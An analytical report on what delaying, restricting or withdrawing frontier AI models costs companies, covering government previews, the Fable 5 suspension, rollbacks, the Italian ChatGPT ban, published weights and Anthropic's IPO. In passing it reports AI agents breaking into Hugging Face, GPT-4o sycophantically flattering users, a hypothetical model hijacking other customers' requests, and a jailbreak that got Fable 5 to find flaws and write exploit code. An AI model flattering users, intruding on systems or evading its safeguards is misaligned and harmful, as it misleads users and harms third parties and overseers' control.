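OpenAI's internal schedule could help settle the question. The case for pressure would be much stronger if OpenAI brought the planned release date forward after the meetings, or if executives refused requests for more testing because of what they had told officials. Testers of GPT-4o described a fixed date of that kind in 2024. For Astra, the claim of pressure rests on the order of events, which has several possible explanations.

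### What officials learned from Astra

A preview also gives officials time to object, as they did with GPT-5.6. On 2 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He called it a "productive process" and said that taking part was voluntary, "but we of course did it". A company has good reason to cooperate if it expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model.

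It is unclear whether officials asked for any changes to Astra. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the public couldn't check what officials were supposed to test or how they would decide that a model was dangerous. Altman described the review favourably, but he was about to sell the model. The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence that a preview can delay a launch, because the government made a specific request and OpenAI publicly objected to making the arrangement permanent.

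Previews can also attract attention from people with no formal role in the review, but some of the scrutiny OpenAI faced that week had another cause. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on 31 July because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, so their request doesn't show that previewing Astra led lawmakers to investigate it.

Officials can learn about a dangerous model long before its developer plans to sell it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April both companies briefed the staff of the same House committee on their models' hacking abilities, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public. During that long hold, the private briefings helped officials prepare for what Mythos could do.

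### Selected customers and public events

By early September, Altman had also previewed Astra to important customers, with the technology journalist Alex Heath present. He told them he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", according to Axios (2026). Disappointing these customers could have cost OpenAI sales more directly than disappointing a senator. But the launch was already close, so the event is weak evidence that a preview forced OpenAI to hurry.

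In an interview with Axios on 2 September, Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and said that progress on safety would probably determine how quickly OpenAI could release them. This encouraged people to expect a new model, but the safety warning made a delay easier to explain, and OpenAI kept most of its freedom to wait because he gave no date.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got Astra first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, though OpenAI's shortage of chips may have been another reason to limit the first release. The staged release let the company meet the expectations it had raised without giving everyone the model at once.

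A company can still hold back a model shortly before a public event. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference in September. That was probably easier than demonstrating the model on stage and withdrawing it a week later.

Giving people limited access to a model can create a stronger obligation than demonstrating it. Selected partners could use GPT-5.6 for real work from 26 June. If OpenAI had found a serious fault before the wider launch on 9 July, postponing that launch would not have affected those partners, but withdrawing the model could have interrupted work they had already started.

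## Interruptions of models already in use

A company that learns something worrying about a model on sale can restrict the most dangerous part of the service and leave the rest running, which usually costs much less than switching the model off. Full withdrawals have been rare, and a government ordered the longest withdrawal of a leading model.

### Steps short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups the ways a developer can restrict a model after release into limits on users, volume, features and uses, followed by shutdown. It treats a return to an older model mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose the service. The table shows what a company needs to have ready for each of these measures.

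| Response | What the company needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Block some users, or serve only approved ones | A way to check who each user is |
| Limit how much each customer can use | Usage meters, and a list of essential customers to exempt |
| Filter answers or turn off a feature | Reliable filters, and features that engineers can switch off separately |
| Forbid certain uses | Knowledge of what customers are building, and contracts that allow a ban |
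| Roll back to an earlier version | A tested older version and enough chips to run it |
| Withdraw the model completely | An alternative for customers, and contracts that permit a withdrawal |

Targeted restrictions can still be expensive. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the following February that cutting off such firms had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Few public figures exist for the cost of other restrictions.

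Turning off one feature tends to cost a company less than turning off the whole model. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. The feature stayed off for about six months, but Gemini's other features still worked, so most users had little reason to leave.

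Some limits that sound mild can break a customer's software. For example, if a developer reduces the amount of text a model can read at once, any program that sends longer documents stops working. A rollback can also break a customer's product if it depends on something only the newer version can do.

O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance what would trigger each restriction and who could order it. In one of their hypothetical incidents, a model hijacks other customers' requests. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, and the head of the night security team then shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. Giving security staff this power reduces commercial pressure on the decision, because the person making it isn't responsible for that month's sales.

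The company also has to notice that something is wrong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists continuous logging and monitoring among the things a developer needs to use these restrictions. But monitoring produces false alarms, and an unnecessary shutdown is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggested a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

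Contracts can make a necessary shutdown harder. If a company promises a customer 99.9% availability, it can interrupt the service for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month without breaking the agreement. O'Brien and colleagues recommended exceptions for safety emergencies, so that a company wouldn't restore a dangerous model just to avoid penalties. They also wanted contracts to require customers in critical fields to have a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person doing the work. They warned that customers might not prepare these backups properly, in which case the contract would protect the AI company but not the people who depend on its customers.

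### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the company received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* summarises an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic could not provide the models to anyone outside the United States or to foreigners inside it. The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

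The order restricted particular users, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The year before, it had managed to exclude Chinese-controlled companies, whose ownership staff could investigate over several weeks, but it could not check the passports of millions of users in one evening.

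Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

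The letter gave no details of the security concern. An official told Axios that the models would stay locked until the government's national security systems were stronger, which could take a few weeks. By this account, the government wanted time to prepare for a powerful model, and fixing one flaw in the safeguards wouldn't have been enough. Axios also reported that the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic has pointed out that it worked with the government to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Both could be true, since officials can help test a model and still want it delayed.

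Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the government "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number can only describe how many people could have used Fable 5, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on it in the three days it was available. Anthropic argued more convincingly that if a narrow way around the safeguards justified a recall, almost no new model could stay on sale, because no developer can yet prevent all such bypasses.

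### What customers used instead

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best general model before Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. AM.ee's Estonian report, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, describes Anthropic's instructions to developers. In the company's own applications, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. API requests for Fable 5 failed, and Anthropic advised developers to switch their software to other models.

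Subscribers had an automatic fallback, but API customers didn't. One reason for the difference is that an older model may answer in another format or handle a long task badly, and a business might prefer an error message to output of unknown quality. But an error also forces the business to choose a new model, which may be a competitor's.

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June, the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed the return, though the suspension had lasted about 18 days, longer than the two weeks in the title. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their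 access as quickly as possible.

The model was slightly less convenient to use after it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When this happened, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Programming is an important use of Claude, so some customers continued to face small interruptions after the suspension ended.

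Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses. These commitments use chips and staff time that could have gone toward earning money or improving models. Anthropic might have made some of these commitments anyway, since it was already working with officials on the review system created in June.

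### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave no figure for its losses in either statement. In its prospectus, it warned that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It didn't say in that warning how much of this had already happened.

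Anthropic's total revenue can't show how much the suspension cost the company. Revenue rose by almost half between the second quarter and the third, according to Financial Express, but the whole suspension fell in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figure could reflect only its later effects. Growth did slow, but thezvi offered several other explanations, including customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's other models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Customers also objected to Anthropic keeping their data for 30 days when they used Fable 5, a rule meant to help it catch misuse.

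The direct loss from subscribers was probably small. Paying subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June and would then have had to buy credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. For ten of the 18 days, therefore, their use would have brought in no additional money, and Anthropic may even have saved some computing then. When the model returned, the company again included it in subscriptions, first until 7 July and later until 12 July.

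Anthropic would have started losing revenue from API customers immediately. But those customers could move much of their work to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic hasn't published how much they moved. Three days of sales, when many customers were still trying the model out, would also be a poor basis for estimating what it would have earned by the end of June.

For most customers, the suspension was more like a late launch than the loss of a familiar tool, because they had worked without Fable 5 the week before and the model they used then was still available. Losing its main model after a year of sales would be much harder on a company, because customers would have built products around the model and stopped preparing for its absence.

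The damage to trust may have been greater outside the United States. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the order might lead foreign customers to choose suppliers in their own countries. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle the dispute within 48 hours, so his forecasts deserve some caution. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run important technology without another government's permission. He mentioned Britain's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. It is unclear whether any large customer left because of the order.

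### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them. It praised terrible business ideas, and screenshots posted online showed it encouraging a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version the next day. The full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to move a very large number of users without overloading the system. Customers had a working chatbot throughout, and there was no sign of significant lost revenue. The previous version was an almost ideal fallback because it had been on sale only days earlier.

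OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update, which had passed its tests, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded flattery and weakened another signal that had limited it.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but there was no specific test for flattery to confirm this. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

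A mistake like this can happen without a rival or launch event. Users' approval is also a commercial measure, since people keep paying for products they like, and here it favoured the wrong decision. The testers who were right had only their impressions to weigh against a favourable number. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when they were hard to measure.

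### When users want the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Thousands of users complained, even though GPT-5 did better on most tests.

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and found that the same requests now gave different results. Others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. The day after the launch, Altman agreed to let paying customers use GPT-4o again, and within a week it was back in their model menus by default. He acknowledged that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before withdrawing GPT-4o again.

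A fallback model can therefore be better by every technical measure and still disappoint its users, which makes it hard to predict from benchmarks what share of use will move to it. This also complicates safety decisions. Users valued GPT-4o partly for the friendliness that had become excessive in April, and if a model is dangerous because people become attached to it, those most affected will object most strongly to its removal.

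OpenAI didn't publish how many people cancelled their subscriptions, and complaints are a poor measure of cancellations because angry users are much easier to find online than satisfied ones. Businesses using GPT-4o through the API kept access throughout the dispute, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to losing it.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. The extra six months had let most people switch at their own pace, which a company can't allow when it finds an urgent danger in a model.

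### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best measurements of what users lose come from the suspension of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered refunds to Italians who had bought a subscription in March. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI must have lost little revenue itself, because Italy was a small part of its market and it had started selling subscriptions only in February.

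In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on programmers by comparing the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time, as did use of Tor, a network that does this.

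A drop of half seems very large, given that ChatGPT was four months old and many programmers hadn't yet adopted it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that experienced programmers got less routine work done during the ban, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The average loss may therefore have been small even in the first days.

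Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian firms whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed firms. That gap seems too large to be explained by the loss of one chatbot for a month. Investors may have expected the ban to last or other restrictions to follow, so the figure probably reflects fears about the future as well as work lost in April.

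Italians could also get around the block, because OpenAI identified them by their internet addresses and a programmer who appeared to be in France could keep using ChatGPT. Nobody could get Fable 5 back this way, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. Losing AI for a month in 2023 also mostly meant doing without a new convenience, whereas by 2026 some companies had software that called a model thousands of times a day. Italy's quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that those companies would cope equally well.

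### How API customers switch during outages

Researchers could use technical outages to study how businesses respond to losing access to a model, because outages happen without warning and affect all users at once. But suppliers rarely publish how much traffic they lose in an outage or how much returns afterward, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Some customers set up their software to switch models automatically. On OpenRouter, for instance, a developer can list several models in order of preference, and if the first returns an error, the service sends the request to the next. These customers leave within seconds and return just as quickly once their first choice is working, unless someone has changed the list. A business that has to adapt its software by hand will leave more slowly, but it has less reason to return after switching. A long interruption is therefore riskier than a series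 of short ones, because it gives slower customers time to finish moving.

Surveys suggest that many businesses could switch AI suppliers but usually don't. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in 2025 that 37% of the large companies it surveyed used five or more models. Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, reported the same year that only 11% of the AI developers it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in customers seeming loyal. These customers were also choosing freely between working products, and they may switch quickly if a model they rely on stops working.

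In June 2025, Anthropic gave the programming tool company Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf looked for Claude capacity from other providers, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. It had other models available from the first day, but it tried hard to keep Claude because its customers specifically wanted it. The dispute was commercial, but a withdrawal for safety would put such a company in the same position, except that it could not buy the model elsewhere.

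Alternatives can also fail when too many users switch to them at once. In June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity had problems on the morning of a large ChatGPT outage. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded them, though neither company confirmed it. If a leading developer withdrew its main model during a chip shortage, its rivals might be unable to serve all the customers who wanted to switch. The developer would then lose fewer customers, but the interruption would be worse for users.

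### Published weights

None of these restrictions works on a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own copy and end the licence, but it can't delete the copies other people have made. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies, and improving the official version doesn't fix the ones already downloaded.

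A developer also cannot fully withdraw a model after its weights leak. In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people continued to share copies. Italy's data protection authority faced a similar limit in January 2025, when it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order could affect DeepSeek's app, but not the published weights of its R1 model, which Italians could still download and run.

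O'Brien and colleagues suggested that cloud providers could offer some control. Running a large model for many people takes many specialised chips, most of which are in a few companies' data centres. Those companies could identify a customer running a dangerous model and shut the model down. This might stop a large illegal service but not a small group with its own hardware, and smaller groups can run more capable models as chips improve.

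A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore avoids most of the cost of withdrawing it later, but only because withdrawing it would achieve so little. Published models can also give other companies less reason to suspend their own. Anthropic said that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of openly published Chinese models. If Anthropic is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to hinder a determined attacker, while Anthropic's customers still lost the use of the model for everything else.

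### Why nobody has tried a long voluntary withdrawal

No AI company is known to have voluntarily withdrawn its main model from customers for weeks. Governments caused the long interruptions of Fable 5 and of ChatGPT in Italy. The GPT-4o rollback was voluntary, but it took a day and left users with a nearly identical product. OpenAI's broad safety pause in September 2026 stopped training and internal work, but customers kept using its released models.

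Earlier voluntary shutdowns involved products few people relied on. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours in 2016 because it was posting racist messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that customers hadn't had time to build anything important on either. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses depended on them.

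So far, companies have usually had a cheaper solution than pausing a model. They could block an account, add a filter or return to an earlier version, and no publicly known fault in a leading model has required more. This may be because the models on sale have been safe enough, but companies may also be interpreting doubtful evidence in favour of keeping them on sale, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

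A voluntary withdrawal could also cost more than a forced one of the same length. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order and could tell its customers that the government had left it no choice. A company that withdrew its own model would have to admit that it had sold something dangerous. Depending on their wording, its contracts might excuse an interruption ordered by the government but not one the company chose. Its rivals could also keep selling models with the same fault.

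O'Brien and colleagues propose one way for AI companies to share that cost. Shipowners have long belonged to protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurance associations whose members pool money to cover large losses. AI companies could form a similar club that paid part of a member's losses when it had to withdraw a model. The club would need strict rules for joining and for payment, because a company that expected others to cover the cost of a withdrawal would have less reason to test its models properly before selling them.

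## What investors are told and how they react

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what could hurt its business, including its own decisions to delay a model. Anthropic made these disclosures in October 2026. Its shares began trading the following month, so outsiders can now also see how the price moves when it announces a delay. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret, because the warnings don't give probabilities and a day's share price reflects many pieces of news at once.

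### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed, among the risks to investors, that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and trade secrets from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes a related warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

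Anthropic also warned that it might discover a dangerous ability only after launching a model and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes this passage.

In an earlier draft, Anthropic explained that delays matter so much to the business because new models drive customers' use of Claude, and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its financial returns as unclear, but didn't disclose its safety spending. The company had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

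Anthropic warns that pursuing its public purpose as a public benefit corporation could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the draft went further, warning of decisions that might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

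thezvi nevertheless thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. In his reading, the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. The pretraining delay is a partial exception, since Anthropic made it alone, but postponing one training run is a much smaller step than slowing down for good.

### What a risk factor proves

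Every company that goes public in the United States has to disclose its risks, and long lists are common, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The list from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's longer list may reflect more danger, more candour or more cautious lawyers. A company has little to lose by adding a warning, while leaving one out can help shareholders sue if the event happens.

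A statement that something "could" happen therefore shows only that the company thought it possible and important enough to mention, not how likely it is or what executives would do about it. Anthropic would need the same warning about its public purpose whether it expected to give up $10 million or $10 billion for safety.

Statements about the past are stronger evidence, because investors can sue if they are false. A company also takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without revealing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. Rulings like this may be why Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay.

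One way to judge the warnings is to check whether anything similar had already happened when Anthropic filed them.

| Warning | Comparable event before the filing |
|---|---|
| Training pauses may delay revenue | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in the summer, then postponed pretraining |
| Anthropic may have to withdraw a model already on sale | The government forced Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June |
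| The company's public purpose may reduce its revenue | Amodei says this has happened many times, but outsiders can't check most of the cases |
| Models may develop too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them | None publicly known |

Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's launches or limit what it earns from its best models. The prospectus confirmed that they could and gave a recent example of a delay, but investors still had to estimate the cost themselves.

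### Two decisions about going public

In June 2026, both leading companies prepared to list their shares. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, which it said gave it "the option to go public". A week later, OpenAI announced it had done the same but might wait, because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

Before the end of the month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had moved its listing to 2027. OpenAI's advisers had told it that it could list in 2026 at a lower price or wait and keep its target valuation of $1 trillion, according to a summary by the technology news site Techzine. Altman called a lower valuation a "non-starter". The Times report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

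In September, Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, Financial Express reported. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some of its training.

The order of events suggests that safety was not OpenAI's original reason for waiting until 2027 to list. If the June report was right, OpenAI had chosen that year before the July break-in. Safety may still have kept it from moving the listing forward, which its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August was still possible if business went well. OpenAI also had business reasons to wait, as its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and its shareholders had expected faster progress against Anthropic.

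Anthropic went ahead with its public offering, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70–78. Trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for a public offering, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion from private investors at the same time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

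In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The high offer price shows that demand was strong despite Anthropic's mission and warnings. Both may still have affected the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same revenue.

### How a listing changes the pressure

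Some delays are more conspicuous at a listed company because it has to publish its results every quarter. If the invented company from the earlier estimates postponed a launch from mid-November to the end of December, it would lose $690 million of revenue in that quarter, or nearly 5% of a normal quarter's $15 billion. That could make an otherwise good quarter disappointing to investors, even if most of the customers eventually arrive.

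John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. At an AI company, safety research might be among the first cuts.

A training pause reduces sales only several quarters later, so quarterly results put less pressure on a company to avoid one. The pause could even improve the current quarter's results if the company uses the freed chips to serve paying customers. Holding back a finished model or withdrawing one from sale immediately reduces revenue, so a stock market listing probably discourages those steps more.

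Private companies still face this pressure, as the disappointment of OpenAI's shareholders shows. But their results are less public, and their investors can't sell as easily. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, which Friar said gave it flexibility.

A listing can also reduce the pressure by bringing in cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of June, and its share sales in November added roughly $107 billion. The total, before fees and any spending since June, is about $239 billion, more than three times the $70.7 billion in computing payments due in the year after September. Anthropic could therefore survive a long delay, though its shareholders might be unhappy with one.

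Investors also couldn't vote to stop it, because the founders can outvote them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. The board has its own safety and risk committee.

The founders have control but still have reason to care about the share price. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If he still has them, the rise on 30 November added about $3.6 billion to their value. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens the personal motive, though a higher price means more money for causes they care about.

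Founder control can also work against caution. The Straits Times pointed to Meta, which agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. Anthropic's structure lets its founders delay a model that investors want released, but it would also let them release one when worried investors want a delay.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

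Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the pretraining of its next model to January. Its shares rose $14.57 that day to close at $106.45, a gain of 15.9%, according to WPXI. The offering's valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's market value. The rise does not by itself show that investors like safety pauses.

Economists use event studies to test claims like this. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, typically from several months of daily prices. The "abnormal return" is the shares' actual return on the day of the news minus the return predicted from the market's movement that day. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 1% and the share falls 3%, its abnormal return is −4.5%.

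That removes the general movement of the market, but not the effect of other news about the same company. Researchers average the share-price changes across many companies' announcements so that unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out. If unrelated news moves each share by about 5% on an ordinary day, the average of 100 independent cases will usually be within about 0.5 percentage points of the true effect. The error for a single company can easily be ten times as large.

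Anthropic's case is particularly difficult because its shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish a normal pattern. The shares had also been volatile. According to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), they opened 34% above the offer price on the first day and closed 17% above it, then fell below it before recovering.

Index funds, which hold whatever shares an index contains, had a separate reason to buy on 30 November, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them at the close of trading that day. MSCI had announced this soon after the listing, so other investors could have bought in advance and sold to the funds. The effect of such buying is also unpredictable. For example, SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index in July.

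Nolan reported that the shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened, less than half of the day's gain in dollars. Index funds tend to buy near the end of trading, so they probably contributed more to the later rise than to the first jump. Minute-by-minute prices and trading volumes might help separate the funds' buying from the reaction to the news, but they couldn't separate the effect of the delay from that of everything else Amodei announced in the same essay.

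Some of that other news clearly mattered to investors. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as attention turned to Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If investors thought Claude could replace those companies' products, they had a reason to invest in Anthropic unrelated to the pause.

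Amodei's proposed laws would also slow Anthropic's competitors. He denied that an incident had caused the delay, which may have reassured investors who had heard the weekend's rumours about encryption. Other investors may have taken the rumours as a sign that Anthropic's models were more powerful than they had thought. OpenAI published its own essay on limiting superintelligence that day, which could have made a slowdown look less costly for any one company.

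Anthropic had disclosed the delay in the prospectus 35 days earlier, so the offering price should already have reflected a delay of more than a month. Investors learned only in November that it would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic also wanted to improve the model's alignment. Tech Trenches made the fair point that Anthropic had presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

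Even a complete surprise might have moved the share price too little to notice. The earlier estimate of $930 million in lost revenue comes to about five cents a share. In a more pessimistic case, the delay would push back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, this would reduce the company's value by about 1.1%, or $1 a share. Only a large loss of customers to rivals would produce a fall that stood out from the stock's ordinary movements.

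The rise in the share price shows that the announcement didn't cause a panic. Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but the rise doesn't show that, since the shares might have risen 17% without the delay.

### Product delays in other industries

Investors have usually punished companies for delaying products. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that had failed to introduce new products by the promised dates. Announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. This is much stronger evidence than one day's change in Anthropic's share price because it covers many announcements.

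A 5.25% fall from Anthropic's value before 30 November, about $1.66 trillion, would be a loss of $87 billion. But the firms in the study had broken a public promise about a product, whereas Anthropic hadn't promised customers a date for its next model and may still make up some of the lost time before launch.

After a missed launch, investors may also suspect that the product doesn't work or that managers have lost control of the project, and lower their expectations for the company's other products. If investors believed that Anthropic was waiting by choice, to make its next model safer, they had less reason to doubt its engineers and may have thought a costly theft or accident had become less likely. If they suspected that the training methods had failed, they probably reacted more like the investors in the study.

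OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model with a planned release month, is more like those product delays. But OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so there was no daily price to measure investors' reaction.

Anthropic could provide a better test if it extends its delay beyond January. The expected start is now public, and by then the shares will have a longer trading history. Even so, the result would be clear only if the announcement came on a day without index changes or other important company news.

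### An imagined pause without end

In a fictional news story posted around 1 April 2026 on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, Anthropic stops developing new models with no date for resuming, although customers can keep using the existing ones. Private trading in its shares freezes, and analysts expect the shares to lose 50–70% of their value if trading resumes. The story puts the company's loss at $150–250 billion.

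A commenter on the story described another version, in which Anthropic finds its best model dangerous, stops deploying it and doesn't finish training the next one. The commenter guessed that the company would lose "perhaps $2 billion/day" of its valuation. Over two months, the loss would be about $120 billion.

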